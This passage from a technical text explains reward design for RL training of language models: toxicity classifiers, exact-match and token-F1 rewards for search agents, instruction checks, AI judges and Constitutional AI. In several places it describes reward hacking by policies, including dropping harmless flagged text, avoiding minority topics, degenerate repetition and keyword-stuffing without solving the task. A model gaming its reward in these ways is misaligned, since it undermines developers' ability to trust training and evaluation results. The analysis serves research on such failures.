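The probabilities of all acceptable replies rise by the same factor, so in theory the replies stay as varied as before. Reducing the share of unwanted replies from 10% to 0.075% also takes a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats. Ziegler and colleagues held theirs near 10 nats during sentiment training, which is large enough that a policy can change a great deal besides its unwanted replies.

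This assumes the classifier scores replies correctly. If the unwanted reply is a politely worded insult and the classifier gives it a toxicity score of 0.1, its reward is 0.9 and its share at β = 0.2 falls only from 10% to 6.3%.

### A classifier trained on a children's comic

In an early test of the idea, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to stop a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 from describing behaviour that breaks social norms, such as violence or rudeness. Their classifier came from *Learning Norms from Stories* by Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), who had trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The character's name therefore labels each sentence without extra annotation. The strips supplied only 1,387 sentences, half of them for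 training.

The classifier was right on 91% of the other half, compared with 82% for human volunteers. On science fiction plot summaries, it was right only 65% of the time. Further training on sentences labelled by crowd workers raised this to 87%. Frazier and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 1,700 sentences to get those labels and a similar set for *Plotto*, a 1920s catalogue of story plots, and kept the 1,000 sentences on which the workers largely agreed. Discarding the disputed sentences probably made the classifier look more accurate than it would be on ordinary text.

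Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on each story collection, then trained it further using the classifier's labels for sentences it generated. When a sentence is labelled non-normative, their penalty multiplies the ordinary prediction loss, unlike the policy-gradient update described earlier. Minimising a prediction loss makes the target words more likely, so the penalty only helps if those words are not taken from the non-normative sentence itself. The paper does not clearly specify where they come from.

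The study's main strength is its human evaluation, in which seventy crowd workers labelled sentences from before and after training, with at least three labels per sentence. The team repeated the experiment with a toxicity classifier on two models, one fine-tuned only on toxic comments and the other on an even mix. The table gives the share of unwanted sentences before and after training.

| Text | According to the classifier | According to people |
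|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% |
| Plotto | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% |
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% |
| Comments, toxic only | 59% → 28% | 57% → 31% |
| Comments, even mix | 38% → 25% | 33% → 29% |

The improvement measured by human labels matched the classifier's almost exactly on everyday stories and *Plotto*. On science fiction, unwanted sentences fell by 55% according to the classifier but by 31% according to the human labels. For the evenly mixed comments, the figures were 35% and 13%, and with 200 sentences per model, the human result could easily be chance. These two cases also started with the fewest unwanted sentences. When unwanted text is rare, a larger share of what the classifier flags is harmless, and the policy can raise its reward by dropping those sentences. This is a mild form of reward exploitation that would have gone unnoticed without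 the human labels.

The same study shows that a convenient classifier can be the wrong choice. Labels from a standard sentiment tool and the norm classifier matched on only 53% of 600 science fiction sentences. A sentence about a brave rescue can contain many negative words, and a cheerful sentence can describe a theft. Training against negative sentiment would therefore have suppressed many acceptable sentences and missed many unacceptable ones.

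### Reinforce-Detoxify

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) used far more labels. Its method, Reinforce-Detoxify, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO, using rewards from a 110-million-parameter classifier. The classifier was trained on a public dataset of about 1.8 million online comments that human raters had labeled for toxicity.

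Nobody labelled the policy's rollouts, but the reward depended on 1.8 million human-labelled texts, 360 times the 5,000 comparisons used for each of Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. Somebody else had already paid for that labelling, which saves the developer money, and the same classifier can train any number of policies. The saving is possible only because websites had their own reasons to collect toxicity labels.

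Faal and colleagues replaced PPO's value model with a second reply to the same prompt, written by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most likely token at every step:

A = R(sampled reply) − R(greedy reply)

If the greedy reply scores 0.9, a toxic sample that scores 0.2 gets an advantage of −0.7 and a clean sample that scores 0.95 gets +0.05. Once the greedy reply is clean, training therefore consists almost entirely of making toxic samples less likely. Using the greedy reply's score as the baseline requires generating one extra reply per prompt but saves the memory a value model would need.

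The team tested the result on 4,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that tends to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Half of the openings were themselves toxic. Each model wrote 20 continuations per opening, and Google's Perspective classifier scored them. The table shows how often at least one of the 20 scored 0.5 or more, with the average score of the most toxic continuation in brackets.

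| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 70% (0.64) | 23% (0.36) |
| DAPT | 45% (0.49) | 14% (0.29) |
| PPLM | 66% (0.61) | 34% (0.43) |
| DExperts | 67% (0.68) | 22% (0.34) |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 4% (0.17) | 0.5% (0.12) |

DAPT continues ordinary training on non-toxic text. The other two alternatives leave the weights unchanged and steer the model during generation. PPLM uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the network's internal activations, and DExperts combines the model's token probabilities with those of two other models, one trained on clean text and one on toxic text.

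The fall from 70% to 4% is large. If every toxic prompt were equally risky, the toxic share of single continuations would have fallen from about 6% to 0.2%. The comparison with the rival methods is less convincing. DExperts had a worse average score than untreated GPT-2 on toxic prompts, and PPLM did worse than untreated GPT-2 on non-toxic ones, so these methods may have been poorly configured for the test. No people judged the continuations. Using Perspective, a different classifier from the one that gave the reward, is a useful safeguard, but both classifiers learned from human ratings of online comments and may well share some mistakes.

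### Scoring each sentence

A single score for a whole reply doesn't show which part was toxic. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead gave a reward after every sentence. The toxicity experiment collected no new human feedback, despite the paper's title. Each sentence's reward was the Perspective toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it.

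Suppose a reply has three sentences, and the toxicity score of the text so far is 0.05 after the first, 0.65 after the second and 0.60 after the third. If an empty text scores 0, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.60 and +0.05. They add up to −0.60, the negative of the whole reply's toxicity. A single reward at the end would be 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Both methods rank replies in the same order, so they encourage the same behaviour and differ only in when the policy receives the rewards.

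Timing matters because of how PPO assigns credit. Early in training, the value model's predictions are close to useless. With λ at 0.95, the setting Haque and colleagues used, a reward at the end of a reply then reaches a token 40 places earlier at only 13% of its strength (0.95⁴⁰). A token five places before the end of its own sentence gets 77% of that sentence's reward. Tokens in the third sentence are also not penalized for the second, because PPO credits a token only with rewards that come after it. A well-trained value model would eventually make the same distinctions, but the policy would need more steps to benefit from them.

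Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, with replies of up to 48 tokens. They measured toxicity by taking the highest Perspective score among four replies to each prompt and averaging over prompts. They used perplexity under a larger GPT-2 as a proxy for fluency, where lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
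| Untreated GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.6 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.8 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.8 |
| One reward per reply | 0.130 | 11.8 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.8 |

Sentence rewards also lowered toxicity much faster during training, but they require one call to the classifier per sentence. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the gain may be specific to that classifier. This applies equally to the two reinforcement learning rows, so it can't explain the difference between them.

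The table also shows a smaller toxicity advantage for reinforcement learning than Reinforce-Detoxify suggests. With one reward per reply, reinforcement learning barely beat DExperts on toxicity (0.130 against 0.136). Its clear advantage was fluency, since both steering methods, DExperts and GeDi, more than doubled the perplexity. A trained policy also needs no extra models at inference, which matters on a phone.

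### Harmless replies that the classifier penalises

Toxicity classifiers can learn to treat the mere mention of Muslims, Jews, Black people or gay people as a sign of toxicity, because online comments that mention these groups are often abusive. Faal and colleagues review earlier studies in which classifiers wrongly flagged harmless comments mentioning such groups, and in which detoxified models became worse at handling minority topics and dialects.

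Under the formula for the best policy, a modest classifier error can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose 5% of a model's replies mention a minority group, all of them harmless, and the classifier gives these a toxicity score of 0.4 and every other reply 0. At β = 0.2, the weight of the replies that mention the group is divided by e², or about 7.4, and their share falls from 5% to 0.7%. The policy has nearly stopped mentioning the group, and its score on a toxicity test would improve.

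Reinforce-Detoxify's classifier was meant to avoid this. Besides toxicity, it learned to predict which gender, religion, race or sexual orientation a comment mentions, so that it could distinguish mentioning a group from abusing it. With these extra tasks, it caught 90% of toxic comments, up from 71%, and raised fewer false alarms overall. The team didn't report false alarms separately for comments about each group, so the results don't show whether the bias was gone.

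The policy was tested on openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, races and religions. For every group, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from between 37% and 52% to between 2% and 3%. Given a prompt about two Asian girls talking, GPT-2 had written about sex and drugs, while the new policy wrote about a film studio. The new continuation is harmless, but a policy that changes the subject whenever a prompt mentions a minority would also do well on this test.

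Fluency suffered in some cases. Perplexity stayed within about 10% of the original for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion. When the team removed the KL penalty, the continuations became a single phrase or word fragment repeated over and over, which the toxicity classifier did not penalize. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, perplexity barely changed in the story models but rose by 14% and 19% in the two models trained against toxic comments.

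### Learning from bad replies alone

Suppression relies on negative advantages, and there is now good evidence of what these do on their own. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, using a program that marked each answer right or wrong. In one version, the model learned only from its right answers, and in another only from its wrong ones.

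Rewards and penalties redistribute probability differently. In the earlier example of three possible tokens, rewarding the 20% token lowers the probability of both alternatives, while penalising it raises them from 50% and 30% to 51.6% and 30.3%. Repeated rewards therefore concentrate the policy on replies it has already tried, while repeated penalties spread the freed probability across the other replies, with more going to those that were already likely.

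The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on a set of competition problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 256 attempts is right, so the score falls when a model's attempts become less varied.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
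| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong answers alone gave almost all of GRPO's improvement and preserved the model's full range of outputs. Training on right answers alone did worse on both measures. They attribute the result partly to strong starting models, since a penalty can shift probability to good alternatives only if the model can already produce them.

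That condition matters for toxicity because, if the most likely alternatives to one insult are other insults, the first penalties will mostly shift probability from one insult to another. On ordinary prompts, where nearly all of a model's replies are harmless, penalties should work well and preserve variety better than rewards for approved replies.

Penalties for wrong answers also stop once the model no longer makes those mistakes, but a classifier's scores keep varying. When only 0.2% of rollouts are toxic, 98% of groups of eight contain none, but the scores within those groups will still differ slightly, say between 0.97 and 0.99. GRPO turns even differences this small into full-sized advantages, so the policy would then be learning the classifier's quirks, including lower scores for certain topics. Rounding the score to 0 or 1 would prevent this, because every reply in a clean group would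 earn the same reward.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to write plausible but wrong solutions. The counterpart for toxicity would be borderline replies, on which a classifier may be least reliable. Faal and colleagues left nearly 400,000 comments out of their main training task because some raters, but fewer than half, had found them toxic.

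### Whether the behaviour is gone

Peng and colleagues compare their method to teaching a model to censor itself. The comparison implies that the model could still produce the text, and researchers have looked inside small models to check. Their studies used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model. DPO comes from the same formula as the suppression example. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β · log Z. The last term cancels when two replies are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss for a preferred reply c and a rejected reply d becomes

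−log σ( β · log( π(c) / ρ(c) ) − β · log( π(d) / ρ(d) ) )

DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum when the preferences match the reward. Unlike reinforcement learning, though, DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, so findings about one method are only indirect evidence about the other.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. A toxicity classifier steered the model into writing the rejected reply in each of the 24,576 training pairs, so the pairs needed no human comparisons. Training cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. For one prompt, a swear word fell from the most likely next word to the third most likely.

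The team had already found neurons that, when active, make toxic words more likely. DPO left these neurons' weights almost unchanged. It made small changes across earlier layers, which shifted the network's internal state so that the neurons became active less often. When the team altered a few weights to make seven of the neurons easier to activate, toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss of fluency.

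Yang, Sondej and colleagues dispute part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They studied the same GPT-2 and three models of 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 neurons most closely linked to toxicity to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 3% in the other two. Most of the effect came from slight shifts across all the neurons. Roughly half the neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, producing a small net reduction.

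The two teams disagree about which neurons matter, but both found that the weights hardly moved. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the penalty for leaving the starting model favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning does the same, so a policy trained on a classifier's score probably keeps its unwanted abilities too. The lower rate of toxic replies may be enough for a model that people can only reach through a company's service. But the weights of small models are often on users' own devices, where anyone with the skill to edit or retrain them may be able to bring the behaviour back.

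## Rewards computed by rules and answer checks

When a task has a definite answer or an explicit rule, a short program can compute a verifiable reward. A toxicity classifier, by contrast, estimates how people would rate a text, and its errors become part of the reward.

### How a program scores a reply

The prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer between fixed markers or, in maths, in a box, so that the program can find it and ignore the reasoning before it. The program then normalises the answer, typically by changing it to lower case and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so that "The Eiffel Tower." and "eiffel tower" count as the same. It compares the result with a reference and returns a number. For programming tasks, it runs the policy's code instead. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes running each solution in an isolated environment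 and giving a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

How a checker finds the answer in a reply affects what the policy learns. The reward in *GRASP* (2026), which trains models to search for information, depends only on the last answer in a reply. It is also capped at 0.25 when a reply contains more than ten answer markers, because a policy could otherwise earn reward by listing guesses. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on maths with a checker that accepted the last number in a reply if it found no boxed answer. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A strict checker that accepted only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy.

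### Exact match, token-F1 and a format floor

Let a be the normalised answer and g the normalised reference. Exact match is all or nothing:

r = 1 if a = g, and 0 otherwise

Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R), or 0 if they share no words

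A format floor gives a small reward to a reply that has the required form but no correct words:

r = F1 if F1 > 0; 0.1 if F1 = 0 and the format is valid; 0 otherwise

Suppose the reference is "University of Paris" and the policy answers "University of Oxford". The two answers share two of their three words, so precision and recall are both 2/3, and so is F1.

| Answer | Exact match | Token-F1 | Token-F1 with floor |
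|---|---|---|---|
| The University of Paris. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University of Oxford | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Paris | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The Sorbonne | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token-F1 measures overlap in wording, which is a poor measure of how close an answer is to being correct. It scores "University of Oxford", the wrong university, higher than "Paris", and it scores "the Sorbonne", a common name for the right one, 0 unless the list of accepted answers includes it. However, it can separate replies that exact match scores the same. If a group contained only the last four answers in the table, exact match would score them all 0, and GRPO would get no training signal from them. Token-F1 would push the policy towards "University of Oxford", which is wrong, but also towards finishing with a short answer of the right kind.

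*DeepResearcher* (2025) gives a badly formatted reply a reward of −1 and any other reply its F1 score. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a gate that gives the F1 score only if the format is valid, and zero otherwise. With the gate, a malformed reply gets the same reward as a well-formed answer with no correct words, so the policy isn't trained to favor the well-formed answer. The floor and the −1 penalty both give the well-formed answer a higher reward.

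### Three rewards for a small search agent

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compared these three rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When it writes a search query, generation stops, a retriever adds the five most relevant passages to the text, and generation resumes. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires two to four linked facts, so the model often has to read one result before writing the next query. The loss excludes the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them.

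The team used GRPO with five rollouts per question and 64 questions per step. They trained with each reward using three random seeds, which control question order and sampling, for nine runs in total. One pass through the 19,968 training questions cost $120 to $140 in rented computing, so to stay within budget the team capped runs with the three seeds at 180, 230 and 312 steps. Every ten steps they tested the model on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training. The main score is the proportion of exact matches, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

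The untrained model scored 0.092. Every trained run scored far higher, and the best run, which used plain token-F1 and trained the longest, reached 0.352. Earlier work on search agents of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters had found reinforcement learning too unstable without distillation from a larger model, but this study used no distillation during training.

Much of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers. During the best run, the share of rollouts that ended without a valid answer fell from 72% to 1%. Most of the early failures had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. If finished answers had stayed as accurate as before, this change alone would have raised the score about 3.5-fold, and the actual increase was 3.8-fold. The comparison is rough because these percentages come from training questions and the score comes from the benchmarks.

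The table gives each run's best score within the first 180 steps, the longest period that all nine runs share, except in the last column, which uses each run's full permitted length.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Mean at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.315 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.294 |

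Within 180 training steps, the exact-match reward produced the lowest exact-match score with every seed, even though it rewards that score directly. It also had the lowest average on token-F1 and on a lenient measure that accepts any answer containing the reference. The results for the two partial-credit rewards were too close to rank.

If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of coming last with all three seeds, and the chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%. The team had singled out exact match as the reward to test, but they hadn't registered a prediction that it would do badly. Longer training also narrowed the gap. With seed 44, exact match rose from 0.249 to 0.318, overtaking the run with the floor (0.309), so it may be slower to start working.

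### Why exact match fell behind

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact-match rewards varied too little within each group. Early in training, only about 4.7% of rollouts matched the reference. If all questions were equally hard, 79% of groups of five would contain no match and contribute nothing to the reward gradient. The real share was probably higher, because correct answers tend to cluster on the easier questions. Even after the match rate had risen to about 21%, 31% of groups would contain no match under the same assumption.

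The team call this explanation a hypothesis because they didn't record how much the rewards varied within groups. The exact-match runs had the smallest gradients with every seed, which fits the hypothesis, but other differences between the rewards could have caused that. If the hypothesis is right, larger groups might help as much as partial credit. With 16 rollouts per question, the share of groups without a match early in training would fall from 79% to 46%.

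In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long conversations. They could fit only four rollouts per question on one GPU, and with so few rollouts, exact-match rewards produced no gradient signal. Switching to token-F1 restored the signal, but the model barely improved, with its average F1 score on one benchmark rising from 0.119 to 0.131 at best.

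Longer answers make all-or-nothing rewards even sparser. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 replies earned a pass-or-fail reward, while 62% earned some reward under versions with partial credit. Some replies that failed had scored about 0.9 out of 1 on the underlying criteria.

The search agents also differed in how often they finished. On the four benchmarks that require several facts, 22.8% of the exact-match models' replies ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the floor. Among finished replies that used two searches, the exact-match models were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for token-F1 and 34.1% for token-F1 with the floor. The exact-match models' main weakness was therefore failing to finish, although this comparison may overstate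 their accuracy if the questions they left unfinished were the hardest.

This suggests a second cause, which could operate alongside the first. Under exact match, a finished wrong answer scores zero, just like an unfinished reply, so the policy learns to stop searching only from correct answers. Token-F1 often gives a wrong answer partial credit, and the floor rewards any well-formed answer.

The floor also makes training reward misleading. At the first measurement, runs with the three rewards had nearly identical exact-match rates, but the average reward was 0.045 for exact match, 0.072 for token-F1 and 0.113 with the floor. With seed 44, the run with the floor later reached the highest training reward of the three but had the lowest peak exact-match rate.

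These results come from one model, one training dataset and three seeds. The team chose each run's best checkpoint from roughly 18 to 31 candidates using the same benchmark questions they used to report its score, which inflates every score, perhaps by different amounts. Exact match trailed plain token-F1 by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, and the team consider only the last gap clearly larger than this selection effect. They didn't compare against SFT, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

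### The opposite result at 3 and 7 billion parameters

Xu, Lu and colleagues found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) that token-F1 did worse than exact match as a reward. They also trained models to search Wikipedia and tested them on the same seven benchmarks.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.297 | 0.422 |
| Token-F1 | 0.288 | 0.391 |
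| Token-F1 with penalties | 0.321 | 0.429 |

With plain token-F1 as the reward, the share of questions the models answered fell sharply during training, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues attribute this to missing answers being penalized no more than wrong ones. When they deducted 0.1 from replies with no answer and another 0.1 from replies with no search, the decline stopped and token-F1 overtook exact match.

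That explanation is incomplete. Exact match also scores missing and wrong answers equally, and token-F1 favors answering more than exact match does, since a wrong answer may earn partial credit. The 0.8-billion-parameter model was trained with the same plain token-F1 reward and never collapsed. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows what triggers the collapse.

Differences in the training algorithm probably explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used PPO with one reply per question, so learning didn't depend on differences within a group of replies, and the disadvantage of exact match proposed in the smaller study didn't apply. They also trained on easier questions, for which exact matches should be more common.

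PPO may also allow more answer avoidance than GRPO. With GRPO and plain token-F1, a reply without an answer gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage can never be positive. With PPO, the advantage can be positive if the value model wrongly predicts a reward below zero. No experiment has tested this. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, however, GRPO was the least stable algorithm under exact match.

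Model size alone doesn't explain the difference either. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that token-F1 worked better than exact match as a reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. But its exact-match reward gave −1 for a wrong answer, while its token-F1 reward never fell below zero, so the comparison changed both the metric and the penalty for wrong answers.

### Partial credit for each step

Token-F1 takes almost no compute, but assigning credit to individual steps of a solution can take a lot. In one method, the trainer cuts a solution at several points, has the policy complete it several times from each point, and scores a step by how much it raises the share of correct completions. Singh and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five cuts and four completions from each. The extra completions accounted for 91% of all generated tokens.

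After the same number of updates, the model trained with step rewards was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward. But 50 updates with step rewards used as many tokens as 584 without them. With equal numbers of tokens, the model with step rewards was 14.3 points less accurate, and with equal training time it was 7.8 points less accurate. Choosing questions that the model was likely to get right about half the time added 0.8 points for the same number of tokens, although doubling the initial learning rate gave nearly the same benefit.

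### Instructions that a program can check

Users often add requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, contains 25 types of these constraints, each with a short checking program. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 29 new types for training and 58 others for IFBench, a test of whether a model can follow types of constraints it wasn't trained on. Their training prompts combined an ordinary request with one or more constraints, and the reward added up the constraints the reply met.

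The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT and DPO. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge general reply quality. For the last column, the team added a bonus or deduction from a reward model trained on general preferences.

| Test | Before | Checks only | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
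| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on checks alone improved performance on unfamiliar constraints but made ordinary replies worse. One prompt contained a maths problem about flower prices, with instructions to include certain keywords and highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

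Checkable instructions can help smaller models too. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports raising a 1.5-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 43.6 to 65.2. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family improved less, from 73.9 to 78.9.

Their reward averaged the scores for all the constraints in a prompt, so a reply that met three of four earned partial credit. Programs checked constraints such as JSON format. For constraints on style, the team trained a classifier without human labels, using replies written with the constraint in the prompt as positive examples and replies written without it as negative ones. When they relied on the classifier alone, another 7-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on IFEval. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a writing benchmark hardly changed, from 4.5 to 4.6.

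Training on instruction checks can also make later training harder. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this way and then tested them on maths. The models increasingly opened with an answer instead of a derivation, and they solved fewer competition problems even with 32 attempts at each. When the team then trained them on maths, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, so GRPO had very few problems with differing results to compare. When the team trained on maths first, the instruction training that followed wiped out much of the improvement in maths. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent this also held back the gains in instruction following. Each set-up had only one training run.

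### What a check can express

A check can reward any property that a developer can define in advance and compute from the reply, using a reference answer or test where necessary. Examples include format, length, required words, a correct final answer and code that passes its tests. The reward covers only what the program examines, so it can go to a reply that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, or to code that passes every test but fails on other inputs.

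Tact has no comparable definition. A program can count the words in a condolence message and confirm that it names the right person, but the same sentence may comfort one reader and hurt another. Harm also depends on context. A paragraph about which cleaning products produce poisonous gas protects most readers but could help someone who wants to hurt others. A program given only the paragraph must score it the same in both cases.

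Rules can check some aspects of honesty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the standard reward for search agents as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Admitting ignorance therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. A developer can change this by giving a reply such as "not enough information" its own reward. If that reward is 0.2, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 20%. But a correct answer backed by an invented source would still get the full reward.

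## Rewards from an AI judge

An AI judge can score any property that a prompt can describe, including properties that no hand-written program can score, and it needs no reference answer. For example, a developer can score the tact of a condolence message by asking a language model whether the message would comfort a grieving reader.

The judge can either label preference pairs for a reward model or score every rollout itself. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) treats both as forms of distillation, because the policy learns from a larger model's judgments.

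### Labelling pairs for a reward model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried both methods at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using PaLM 2 models that the paper identifies by size class instead of parameter count. The policy was always Extra-Small, and the judge that labelled pairs was usually Large.

To label two summaries of a Reddit post, the judge receives a prompt with instructions, the post, the summaries numbered 1 and 2, and the ending "Preferred Summary=". The software takes the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than a written verdict, and rescales them to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.54 and 0.06 become 0.9 and 0.1.

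Judges often favour a summary because of its position, so the software repeats the question with the summaries swapped and averages the two scores. If summary A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.65. If a judge always gave 0.9 to the second summary, A would get 0.1 when first and 0.9 when second, which averages to 0.5, or no preference.

The judge can also be prompted to explain which summary is better before it answers. The software adds that explanation to the prompt, then reads the two probabilities. With a short prompt, this raised agreement with human preferences from 76.1% to 77.5%. Worked examples didn't help on summaries, and adding eight of them to a detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

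The reward model then learns from these fractional labels. If t is the label for reply A and g is A's score minus B's, the loss is

−t · log σ(g) − (1 − t) · log(1 − σ(g))

This loss is smallest when σ(g) = t, so the ideal gap between the scores is log( t / (1 − t) ). For a label of 0.65 the ideal gap is 0.62, while a label of 1 would push the scores apart without limit. Fractional labels therefore train the policy toward only a small gap when the judge is nearly undecided.

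### Scoring each rollout directly

A reward model trained in advance can become outdated. It usually learns from replies that the starting policy wrote, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, and its later replies look less and less like those in the training pairs. Developers can keep collecting new pairs and retraining the reward model, which takes time, or they can have the judge score the policy's current replies. The judge is a general language model that was never fitted to one policy's early replies, so it doesn't become outdated in this way.

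Lee and colleagues asked the judge to rate each reply from 1 to 10. The software reads the probability of each possible rating, rescales these to add up to one, and computes the average rating:

s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the probability-weighted average is s = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. This average is then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A linear rescaling, (s − 5.5) / 4.5, would turn 7.1 into 0.36. The average also separates replies with the same most likely rating. For example, a reply with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same three ratings would score 6.9.

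Direct scoring takes more computation. Labelling the summary dataset's 92,000 pairs in both orders takes about 184,000 judge calls, and developers can reuse the labels in later training runs. Scoring every rollout directly takes roughly 935,000 calls, because the policy trained on about 117,000 posts for eight passes, and each new run needs new calls. Training also has to wait for the judge before each update. The team used the Extra-Small model as the direct judge to reduce computation.

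People preferred summaries from the policy trained on direct scores in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length. The other policy was trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small judge's labels. The team suggests that staleness and information lost when the reward model imitates the judge may explain the difference. But the reward model had been trained from the start on other models' summaries, which came from an older OpenAI dataset. Direct scoring also rates one reply at a time, so the order of replies can't bias it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

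### Constitutional AI

A judge needs a standard for comparing replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback guided by a written list of principles. The team at Anthropic wanted to avoid human labels for harm while training a model to refuse harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 principles, many of them overlapping. Under one, the judge chose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

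The method starts with supervised learning. A helpful model, already trained with human feedback, answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. It is then prompted to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and then to rewrite it. This repeats until each prompt has four revisions. SFT on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful replies, produces the starting policy. Asking for criticism first gave better revisions in small models but made little difference in large ones.

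The starting policy then wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a judge picked the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. As in the Google study, the label came from the probabilities the judge assigned to the two options. The team combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons, which replaced human labels for harm, with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. It then trained a reward model on both and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

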